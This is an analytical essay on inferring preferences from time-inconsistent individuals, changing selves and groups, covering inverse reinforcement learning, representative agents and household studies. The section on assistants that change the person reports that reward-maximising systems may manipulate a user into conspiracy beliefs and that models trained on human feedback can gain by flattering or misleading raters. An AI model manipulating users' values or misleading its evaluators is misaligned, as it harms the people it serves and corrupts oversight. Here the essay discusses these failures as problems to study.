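*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the same choice with both payments delayed by 30 days. The table gives discounted values for δ = 0.9 and k = 1, counting each dollar as one unit of utility.

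| | $100 today | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 99 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |

The exponential discounter takes the $100 in both cases, because 30 extra days reduce both values by the same factor. The hyperbolic discounter takes the $100 if she can have it today, but plans to wait for the $110 if both payments are a month further away. Nine days before the $100 is due, both options are worth 10 to her, and after that she prefers the smaller sum. Reversing a plan like this without new information is called time inconsistency.

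The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in 1955. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) credits him with showing that only exponential discounting lets a person re-plan at every date without contradicting her earlier plans. Anyone who discounts differently can protect a plan with a commitment device, such as asking a friend to hold the money until day 31, or choose only plans she will later carry out. Strotz treated her underlying tastes as fixed and attributed the reversal to her discounting.

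Because she favours the $110 on some days and the $100 on others, a noisy-choice model that ignores discounting would represent her as careless or nearly indifferent, though she may be neither.

### Two diners on a grid

Evans and colleagues built these reversals into the rationality model. Their simulated diners walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a diner can enjoy a doughnut at first and regret it soon afterwards. The diners discount hyperbolically and are either naive or sophisticated planners. A naive planner wrongly expects her future self to value the options as she does now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts her own future choices.

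Suppose that a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −9 a step later, that a meal at the cafe gives 2 and then 8, and that k is 1. The options have these values at the starting point:

| Option | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut store | 2 | 10/3 − 9/4 = 1.08 |
| Doughnut store on the short route | 3 | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.70 |
| Cafe by the short route | 5 | 2/6 + 8/7 = 1.48 |
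| Cafe by the long route | 7 | 2/8 + 8/9 = 1.14 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the short route. At the door of the doughnut store, she values the doughnut at 10 − 9/2 = 5.5 and the cafe, two steps further on, at 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.67, so she goes in. Beth, who has the same tastes but is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same and takes the long route. If there were no long route, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut store, since she would end up with a doughnut anyway.

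Alice's path is an inefficient way to reach either kind of food, because she could have got a doughnut closer to where she started. The inference program estimates tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together. Unless Alice is very erratic, her path implies that she is naive. In that case, she must value the cafe more than the doughnut, because she headed for it, but not by enough to walk past the store. Beth's detour also suggests a preference for the cafe, but it would look the same if she had set out for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

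Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the cafe twice rated temptation highest as an explanation, with Alice giving in to it and Beth avoiding it. In the second, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. They gave false beliefs and plain preferences (she likes the second store's doughnuts better) more often than temptation, and the people and the model agreed on the three best explanations for each path.

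In the third experiment, 50 people saw one diner choose the doughnut store twice and the cafe once, and 54% of them judged that she preferred the cafe. The model gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. A model that does not allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts, because the diner chose them more often.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 50 judges, 54% is 27 people, only two more than half. The usual 95% margin for a sample this size is about 14 percentage points, twice the 7 that Evans and colleagues report, so the answers are consistent with random guessing between two options. The two percentages also measure different things, since 54% is a share of judges and 59% is a probability. If every judge had thought the cafe 59% likely, all 50 might have answered "the cafe".

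The method also depends on a decision about which of Alice's preferences are her real ones. Evans and colleagues take them to be the undiscounted utilities, which are 10 for the cafe and 1 for the doughnut. On that view, her preference at the door of the doughnut store comes from a bias. Someone else could treat her preference at the door as the real one, and her earlier intention as the result of a bias towards sensible-sounding plans. Her path fits both views, so choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

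The case for siding with the earlier self is stronger in another of the paper's examples, in which a person smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. But that case depends mostly on the regret and the wish, which would not appear in a record of movements on a grid.

### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Behavioural economists use a similar method, called preference purification, which treats a person's inconsistent decisions as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what she would have chosen without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this pictures a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The shell produces the errors, and the inner agent has all the authority. Psychologists have explained many of the errors, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or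 why its preferences would be consistent. Evolution also gives little reason to expect such an agent, because deliberate reasoning is younger than the mind's fast, automatic processes and may do little more than assist them.

Their central thought experiment concerns Joe, who eats at a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominently displayed. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. For a purifier, SuperReasoner's choice shows what Joe really wants. But suppose the enjoyment of cake and the health benefits of fruit don't settle which is better. SuperReasoner still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is at the front of the counter, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

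In a field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, whatever the delivery time. Letting today's hunger decide next week's snack seems irrational, but that doesn't tell us whether the mistake was choosing the healthy snack or the unhealthy one.

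*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* uses the kind of model that Infante and colleagues criticise, which combines a fixed utility function with false beliefs and discounting. Its treatment of false beliefs stands up fairly well to their criticism. A diner who walks to a closed noodle shop has made a mistake by a standard everybody shares. Infante and colleagues accept comparable cases, such as customers who pay one energy supplier more than another charges for an identical product.

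Discounting is harder to defend. Self-control means keeping to a plan, so asking what Alice would do with perfect self-control doesn't help until somebody decides that the plan she made at the start is the one to keep.

Beth provides better evidence, because she walks two extra steps to keep herself away from the doughnuts, which shows her opposing her own later choice. Infante and colleagues concede that models with two competing systems may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit, or former users who avoid situations that could tempt them. Beth resembles these people, and it seems reasonable to say that at the start of her walk she wants not to eat a doughnut later. Her detour does not settle whether this earlier preference should override the later one, because a person with an eating disorder may also take detours to avoid food.

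*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, roughly how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that the idea behind purification can rest on structural rationality alone and so doesn't need an inner rational agent. This is a fair answer to the complaint about psychology. But an inconsistent set of preferences can usually be made consistent in several ways, and coherence alone doesn't determine whether the apple or the chocolate bar should count as the person's preference.

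Infante and colleagues do not object to what they call regularisation, in which an analyst adjusts inconsistent data to fit a convenient model and claims only that the result is useful. Designers of value-learning systems could settle for this too, but they would then have to stop describing the inferred utilities as what Alice really wants. If they built a robot to steer her past the doughnut store, they would need another justification, such as her consent.

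### Preferences that change for good

Alice's tastes stay the same throughout her walk, but over a lifetime a person's tastes change, sometimes as a foreseeable result of their own decisions. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and then wrote a book about such choices, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). His values at the time might have favoured staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might have favoured adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew explains that he treats himself as a collective of selves with different values, gives each self a weight, and chooses by the weighted average of their utilities.

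Another of his examples is emigration. Suppose a woman about to move abroad is deciding whether to return home after five years. Her present self assigns a utility of 10 to returning and 4 to staying. She expects her later self, after living abroad, to assign 3 to returning and 9 to staying. If her present self has 60% of the weight and her later self 40%, returning scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 and staying scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0, so she plans to return.

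The main objection is that nobody has settled how to choose the weights for a series of decisions. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem, though they consider the proposal a significant step. If the person reassesses the weights each time, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. In the example, the woman's later self becomes her present self after five years. If the present self always gets 60% of the weight, returning now scores 5.8 and staying scores 7.0, so she stays. She has reversed her plan much as the hyperbolic discounter did, although she foresaw her change of taste exactly. Fixing the weights in advance would prevent the reversal, but the self who fixes them has an obvious interest in the outcome.

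Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and utilities can be cleanly separated. The woman's present rating of 4 for staying may already include some concern for the person she will become, in which case a separate weight would count that concern twice. The method also assumes that the two selves' utilities are on the same scale, which requires comparing them somewhat as one would compare the utilities of two different people.

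Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, divides the person more finely, into time-slices, each of which is the person at a single moment. Hedden holds that, when we judge whether someone is rational, two time-slices of the same person are related in much the same way as time-slices of different people. As Lenman summarises part of this view in *Reasons without Humans*, every requirement of rationality concerns a single moment. Hedden's reasons include puzzle cases about identity. For example, if a machine replaced a man with two perfect copies, it would be hard to say which was bound by his earlier plans, and what each should now do doesn't seem to depend on the answer. On this view the hyperbolic discounter may not be irrational when she changes her mind, since each of her time-slices can be choosing well by its own standards.

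The usual objection is that some conduct looks irrational only when we consider several moments together. Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* describes someone who trades a banana for an apple and then trades back. If each swap cost him a penny, he would have paid two pence for the banana he started with. This seems irrational, yet it isn't obvious that he broke any requirement at either moment. Longer projects raise a similar doubt. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* observes that finishing a degree takes time and a fairly stable commitment to one subject. Hedden's *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, provided they derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

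Hedden's thesis is about what rationality requires, and it is compatible with people having preferences that last for years. Value learning is possible only if preferences last for some time. A time-slice makes at most one choice, and one choice is very little evidence about a utility function. The man who took an apple on 88 days out of 100 was at least a hundred time-slices, and we could estimate the strength of his taste only by assuming that they all shared it. So even if Hedden is right about rationality, a researcher can't model each time-slice separately. She can instead model a stretch of life, and check whether a utility function fitted to the beginning of it still predicts the choices at the end.

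### When the assistant can change the person

Pettigrew and Hedden are mainly concerned with people who choose for themselves. An AI system that acts for someone may also influence who that person becomes. Carroll and colleagues represent this by adding a cognitive state, θ, to the Markov decision process. It covers anything in the person that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, and each θ has its own reward function. After every action a, the transition function

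T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of each next state of the world together with each next state of the person. The system's actions can therefore alter the standard by which she judges them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer until it stops. Ordinary Bob rates being shown them at −100, and the believer rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. Carroll and colleagues also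 prove a more general result for cases where a person can change irreversibly from one reward function to another. If the person's long-run average reward after the change would be higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help. A system that considers only the next click will serve clickbait, which gets a good reaction now but makes users distrust later recommendations. Planning further ahead would lead the system to avoid it.

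Respecting the preferences a person starts with has problems too. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
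| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts Bob even if the system acts only once |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on those selves; still pushes Derek |
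| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, if the system leaves the natural course of change alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Serves clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers select | Designers may select wrongly; can still push the person away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

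They liken the usual way of training language models on human feedback to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then gain by flattering or misleading the rater. They list Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and the diner study by Evans and colleagues, which corrects for cognitive biases, as examples of privileged reward. They also doubt that anyone has a single "true reward function", or that a designer could find it if it existed.

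Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system follow a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, it picks one that can't be improved under some of these reward functions without scoring worse under others. The rule resembles a proposal in the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without restricting them. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards, but, as Pettigrew explains, they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, he suggests requiring approval both before and after, and ParetoUD extends this to every self that the system could bring about.

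The rule therefore gives a veto even to versions of a person that only manipulation would produce. A system that helped Bob avoid conspiracy videos sent by his friends could fail the test, because the conspiracy believer he might have become would object. Excluding that believer would require judging which influences are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues designed the rule to avoid such judgements.

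The mathematics also cannot determine whether the system should influence Bob. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which Bob dislikes at first and then loves, the numbers can stay the same, but many people would now want the system to influence him. The examples are deliberately simple, involve no human data, and assume the system knows in advance how any action would affect Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the ambiguity remains even with full knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

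Later work also questions the assumption that preferences are fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging a system by whether it satisfies expressed preferences can't show whether it respects a person's agency or gains her compliance by shaping what she wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant also treats preferences as fixed when it aims to satisfy the user's currently inferred preferences.

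*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements shifted between sessions. Some of them used fewer features of the cases in later sessions. If they had started taking shortcuts, an AI system should probably follow their earlier judgements, which they made after considering more of the information. If they had worked out which features mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Designers would need to know what caused the change, and they may not be able to work that out from the judgements alone.

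## Treating a group as a single agent

Because the members of a group act at the same time, they can together produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen. A group's behaviour can therefore be regular and fully recorded without revealing anything the group prefers. One person's successive selves, by contrast, act in turn, so every recorded action was chosen by one of them.

### Two fishers on a lake

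Two people, A and B, fish the same lake. Each day each of them either holds back or overfishes, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A overfishes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of them earns 1 more by overfishing than by holding back, whatever the other does. So both overfish and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

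Suppose they follow the noisy-choice model with b = 2. Each then overfishes on about 88% of days. A researcher watches for 1,000 days and models the pair as one chooser with four options, also with b = 2. The researcher infers the difference in utility between two options by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the number of days on which the pair chose each, then dividing by b.

| Outcome | Days | Inferred utility for the pair | Actual total payoff |
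|---|---|---|---|
| Neither overfishes | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Only A overfishes | 105 | 1 | 4 |
| Only B overfishes | 105 | 1 | 4 |
| Both overfish | 776 | 2 | 2 |

The inferred ranking is the reverse of the true one. An AI system that acted on it would help the fishers empty the lake, perhaps by finding them cheaper nets. Another thousand days of data would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

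A method that models two agents in equilibrium assumes that each fisher responds sensibly to the other. From A's choices, given B's behaviour, it infers that overfishing is worth 1 more to A than holding back, and it infers the same about B. Both inferences are correct, and neither implies that either fisher prefers an empty lake.

They don't show that the fishers would prefer mutual restraint, either. A never chooses what B does, so A's choices don't show how much B's overfishing harms A. If A got 1 from overfishing and 0 from holding back regardless of what B did, A would behave the same way. To learn whether both prefer restraint, the researcher could assume that each fisher values his own catch and find out how the catches depend on each other. She could also watch what the fishers do about one another's fishing, such as petitioning for a quota or paying for a warden.

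### When one chooser can stand in for many

Economists have long modelled economies with a representative agent, an imagined individual whose choices match the total behaviour of a group. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial".

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman published the best-known condition for such an agent to exist. At given prices, an extra pound must change spending on each good by the same amount, whoever receives it. If A would spend 30p of an extra pound on fish and B would spend 10p, moving £100 from B to A raises total spending on fish by £20. A single agent would have no reason to change its spending, because prices and total income are the same as before.

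Kirman describes two cases in which a representative does exist. In one, everyone has the same tastes and spends the same proportion of income on each good, however rich they are. In the other, tastes differ, but each person's proportions still don't vary with income, and each person's share of total income is fixed. He thinks few economists would find either case plausible.

Without such conditions, the total can behave in almost any way. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu established this in the 1970s for excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. Only three properties are guaranteed when we add up textbook consumers. Total excess demand has no sudden jumps as prices change, its total value is zero because people spend what they have, and it depends only on relative prices. Debreu showed that for any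 function with these three properties, some population of textbook consumers would produce it, provided no price gets too close to zero. A population of consistent people may therefore choose basket x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x. Kirman and Koch found that this result holds even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

These results are roughly the reverse of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that one agent's behaviour fits any reward function. They show that almost any total behaviour fits some population of perfectly rational agents, so inconsistency in a group's total behaviour is not evidence that its members are inconsistent.

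Consistency in a group's total demand is also weak evidence about its members. Kirman describes an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which people's tastes vary so widely that total demand is well behaved even if individuals do nothing more than keep within their budgets. At the limit of this variation, total demand matches the choices of one textbook consumer. A utility function would then fit the economy extremely well, although its members might not be maximising anything.

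Even when a representative agent exists, its preferences can be the opposite of those of everyone in the group. Jerison constructed the first numerical example in 1984, with two people who each receive a fixed share of total income. The representative prefers what the pair buys in situation a to what it buys in situation b, while both people prefer what they get in b. The fishers were in a similar position because each harmed the other, but the two people in Jerison's example only buy goods and do each other no harm.

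The record for such a case can't contain a direct choice between the two total baskets. In situation a, each person preferred their basket from b, so they must have been unable to afford it, and the two b baskets together must have cost more than the pair's total income. In situation b, the total basket from a must have been unaffordable, because the representative would otherwise have bought it. The ranking of the two baskets therefore comes entirely from choices made at other prices. Although those choices are good evidence of what the pair will buy, they don't reliably show whether the pair is better off.

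Acting on a representative agent's preferences can also change the group's behaviour so that the agent no longer represents it. In one of Kirman's examples, a regulator considers tightening the rules on borrowing to buy shares, which would affect only some investors. After the change, the investors' total behaviour may again match that of a single chooser, but a different one. An AI system has this problem whenever its help reaches some members of a group more than others, as nearly all help does.

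Defenders of representative agents say that they are a convenient way to study totals and that nobody takes them literally. This defence is reasonable for forecasting fish sales at prices close to today's, but it doesn't justify reading the representative's utility function as a description of what people want.

Fitting a single chooser to a mixed population can also produce very strange tastes. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated an economy of different people who cannot fully insure themselves against bad luck through financial markets or freely adjust their working hours. Explaining the simulated totals for employment, consumption and wages as one household's decisions would require a utility function that changes over time or has a shape economists normally rule out. Data for the United States often lead to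 the same result. A value learner could easily conclude from such data that a nation's tastes had changed, when the apparent change came from adding up different people's decisions.

Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when a representative agent has preferences of the same form as those of the people it represents. They find that this happens only if individual utility functions are linear in the allocation and additively separable in any parameter on which people differ, such as risk aversion or the discount factor.

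Treating a group as a single agent can go wrong when its members discount the future at different rates. Suppose two people both discount exponentially, with daily factors of 0.95 and 0.5, and the pair maximises the sum of their discounted utilities. They choose between $100 and $130 a day later, with each dollar counting as one unit of utility.

| | Patient person | Impatient person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
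| $100 today | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| $130 tomorrow | 123.5 | 65 | 188.5 |
| $100 in 10 days | 59.9 | 0.1 | 60.0 |
| $130 in 11 days | 73.9 | 0.1 | 74.0 |

The patient person always waits and the impatient one always takes the $100, so neither ever reverses a plan. But the pair takes the $100 if it is available today and plans to wait if it is ten days away. A researcher who modelled the pair as one person would conclude that this person was time-inconsistent, like a hyperbolic discounter, and might look for a weakness of will that neither of them has.

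### Tests on households

A household is about the smallest group that economists treat as one agent, and they have data to test the assumption. If a couple acts as a single agent, which partner receives the money should not affect how the couple spends it, a prediction economists call income pooling.

The couple's responses to prices should also be symmetric. Say the price of beer rises by a penny and the couple gets just enough extra money to be as well off as before. The change in the number of books they buy should equal the change in the amount of beer they buy when the price of books rises by a penny and they are compensated in the same way.

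Browning and Chiappori tested these predictions in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), using a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. They also tested a "collective" model, in which each partner has a separate utility function and the couple's choices leave no way to make one partner better off without making the other worse off.

| Prediction tested | People living alone | Couples |
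|---|---|---|
| Symmetric price responses | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Income pooling | Does not apply | Rejected |
| Predictions of the collective model | Does not apply | Not rejected |

This is persuasive because people living alone passed the symmetry test. If couples had failed it because people in general are inconsistent, or because the equations described demand badly, people living alone should have failed it too. Their result also gives some support to treating a single person as one agent, at least for ordinary shopping.

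The collective model predicts that, for a household of k members, the table of compensated price responses is the sum of a symmetric table and one of rank k − 1 (Preston 2000). For a couple, this means that all the asymmetry has a single source. A change in prices may shift the balance of influence between the partners, and that shift changes what they buy. Three people have two such balances, so their price responses can be asymmetric in more complicated ways. In principle, a researcher could use purchases alone to estimate the smallest number of people who must have influenced them. This would be a useful check for a value learner that doesn't know how many people's choices a record reflects.

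Passing a test doesn't prove the collective model, and other households have failed such tests. Christopher Udry found that families in rural Burkina Faso did not divide inputs such as labour efficiently between the plots that different members controlled. Such a household doesn't maximise even a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and modelling it would require describing how its members fail to cooperate.

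Income pooling is hard to test with ordinary survey data because couples partly decide who earns what. For example, a woman who takes a job may buy more clothes because she needs them for work. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) avoided this problem by studying a change in British policy in the late 1970s, which moved a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives. If couples pooled their income, the change would have had no effect on what they bought. In data from the Family Expenditure Survey, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's at the time of the change. Clothing is useful here because researchers can usually tell from survey data who it is for.

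A comparison of spending before and after a reform could also reflect other changes in the same years. Later work using household-level data largely dealt with this worry. It found that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense, and that married couples without children, whom the reform did not affect, showed no similar shift.

It is less clear whether children benefit whenever mothers get the money. A later analysis of changes in the amount of child benefit found that parents spent extra benefit on goods for adults, but also that they spent the benefit differently from other income. That difference is hard to reconcile with a single chooser who cares only about total income.

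A value learner that fitted one utility function to a family's shopping before and after the British reform would have inferred that the family had come to care more about children's clothes. But the parents' tastes may have stayed the same while the mother gained more control over the money.

### Inferring rewards for large populations

Machine learning researchers face the same choice when they apply IRL to traffic, online markets or crowds. Modelling all the agents jointly is infeasible because the number of combinations of states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A mean field game simplifies the problem by assuming that the agents are identical and each responds to the overall distribution of agents (the mean field) instead of to every other agent separately. With a thousand boats on a large lake, the mean field could be the share of boats that overfish.

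A method from 2018 treats the whole population as one agent. In its Markov decision process, the state is the mean field, an action is a rule that every agent follows, and the reward is the population's average reward. Standard IRL can then infer this reward from a record of the population's behaviour.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, show that this works only if the agents are fully cooperative, each trying to maximise the population's average reward. The best policy is then the one a central controller would choose for everybody, which for the thousand boats is to hold back. Independent boats instead settle into an equilibrium in which each does what is best for itself. If the record comes from such an equilibrium, the method finds the wrong reward function, as it did with the two fishers, because it looks for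 one under which the observed behaviour would have been best for the whole population.

Chen and colleagues make an exception for games with only one equilibrium, saying that this equilibrium must also be the best outcome for the population. The fishing game is a counterexample, because its only equilibrium is for everybody to overfish, which is the worst outcome in total. The population-level method therefore fails in more cases than they acknowledge.

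Their own method takes the mean field as given and searches for an individual reward function under which each agent's behaviour is the best response to that mean field. They compared the two methods in five simulated settings with 100 agents each. After inferring the rewards, they changed how the environment worked and calculated the best policy for the population under the inferred reward. The table gives the distance between this policy and the best policy under the true reward, averaged over ten runs. Lower numbers are better.

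| Setting | Cooperative? | Individual-level method | Population-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms investing in product quality | No | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Malware spreading | No | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | No | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Yes | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Choosing left or right | Yes | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The investment and malware results fit the theory well, although the population-level results for malware varied widely between runs. The difference in rock-paper-scissors is small compared with the variation. Using the wrong model also worsened results only modestly in these settings. In the investment game, for example, the true optimum scored −35.05, the individual-level method −35.54 and the population-level method −35.92.

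The individual-level method has the same limitation as the two-agent model of the fishers. In the investment game, each firm's reward includes a loss of 0.2 times the average quality in the industry. A single firm among very many can't change the average, so this term doesn't affect any firm's behaviour and can't be inferred from it. But the term matters a lot to whether the industry as a whole should invest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions may explain the same equilibrium, and they aim only to find one of them. That may be enough to predict the firms' behaviour in the same environment, but not to advise the firms as a group.

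Real populations probably fall somewhere between full cooperation and full selfishness. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) treat altruism as a parameter to infer, ranging from independent agents to full cooperation. In their experiments, they recovered both altruism and the cost of labour from noisy observations.

Suppose each fisher in the fishing game gives the other's payoff a times the weight of his own. Overfishing raises his own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so it is worth 1 − 3a to him, and he prefers to hold back when a is greater than 1/3. If each fisher overfishes on 73% of days, b × (1 − 3a) is about 1. The fishers could be careful and have some concern for each other (b = 2 and a = 1/6), or careless and have none (b = 1 and a = 0). To measure altruism, the researcher again needs independent knowledge of how reliably people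 choose.

### Groups organised to act as one

All this counts against treating a group as an agent by default, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act to make the world fit that specification. To meet these conditions, a group needs judgements that are consistent enough to act on, and it can lack these even if each member's judgements are consistent.

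Their best-known illustration is the discursive dilemma. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. The law makes her liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
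| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for liability and denies that she is liable. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts all members equally, and settles every proposition by the same rule, based only on the members' opinions on that proposition. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements on connected questions like these. The theorem is related to Arrow's theorem about voting.

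The court can avoid this inconsistency by not voting on every proposition separately. For example, it could vote on the two conditions and deduce the verdict. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges believe that she isn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's attitudes depend on those of its members, but not proposition by proposition, so we can't infer them from a poll of the members. A researcher who models such a court as a single agent may well predict its later rulings better than one who models three separate judges, because the court has to stay consistent with its earlier findings.

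One objection is that the same judges would have reached the opposite verdict by voting on it directly. The verdict therefore seems to reflect the court's procedure more than any view of the court's own, and whoever chose the procedure may have decided the outcome. This objection has some force when somebody picks the procedure case by case, but much less if the court has used the same procedure for decades and corrects its departures from it. We still attribute a person's conclusions to her, even though they also depend on how her mind happens to combine conflicting considerations.

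The fishers could become a group agent too. Suppose they form a cooperative, agree on a quota, pay a warden to enforce it and meet every year to revise it. Both now limit their catch, and a method that models the cooperative as one chooser correctly infers that it prefers restraint. The fishers can now choose a joint outcome and hold each other to it, though their tastes and the lake are unchanged. Such arrangements can leave evidence, such as minutes, contracts and penalties, which a value learner could look for before fitting a single utility function. This evidence would still not show whose interests the cooperative serves, since A might have set the quotas to suit himself.

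### Agents made of agents

Both the cooperative and its members may be worth modelling. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of "hierarchical agency" to describe agents composed of other agents, such as companies and their departments or states and their citizens. He proposes a working test based on Dennett's intentional stance, in which a hierarchy exists when it is useful to treat at least two layers as agents.

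Kulveit wants the theory to represent both layers with the same kind of mathematical object, which existing theories tend not to do. Game theory usually describes the players on one level, and the economics of institutions treats the members as agents but the institution as a set of rules. He also wants the theory to let the layers hold different beliefs and have goals about one another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. It should be able to express, for example, that a larger agent is kind to its parts.

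With such a theory, a value learner could infer the goals of a company and its employees from the same record of behaviour, and notice where they conflict. If staff at a firm work late every evening, the learner would not have to choose between concluding that they love their jobs and concluding that the firm likes long hours. Kulveit has described what the theory should do but hasn't yet produced it. He compares the current state of the subject to the understanding of conflict and cooperation before game theory.

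A commenter on his proposal offered a simple model in which a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and a utility function would make it the single best choice. The same test applies to several agents taken together. If two players each toss a fair coin, each can have intent individually, because a player facing an opponent who guesses well does best by being unpredictable. They have no collective intent, because a single agent controlling both players would do at least as well by picking one of the four possible results outright. The model neatly separates individual from collective intent, but it is too permissive to test what a group wants. Two fishers who always overfish would count as collectively intending to overfish, since some utility function ranks that outcome first.

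In 2025, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", which treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete. He starts from the standard view that rational agents who merge into a larger rational agent should give it a weighted sum of their utility functions. Suppose that Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. The merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, and a tiny bribe could decide the matter. It can't strictly prefer to toss a coin, because the expected utility of a coin toss is only the average of the utilities of the two results.

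Ngo concludes that members would do better to agree on a procedure than on a utility function, and that nobody should be able to gain by lying under that procedure. Lying is a concern because the only general way to learn the members' utilities is to ask them. One familiar procedure is to let Alice cut a cake and Bob choose a piece. For larger coalitions, Ngo suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to select plans and votes to settle values. The coalition's beliefs would then be the market's prices, and its goals would be the results of its votes.

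One commenter replied that if slices really don't lose value, both should agree to give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, since each expects to gain on average. Another argued that merging agents will want an outcome that can't be improved for one without making another worse off, and that maximising a weighted sum is how to reach it. Ngo pointed out to the first commenter that the deal rewards people for misreporting their costs and gives the loser a reason to back out. Both sides seem right about different agents, since a weighted sum works well for members who know each other's preferences and can make binding commitments, and much less well for everyone else. Ngo presents his theory as half-formed, and hasn't shown that bargaining would lead to the arrangement he describes.

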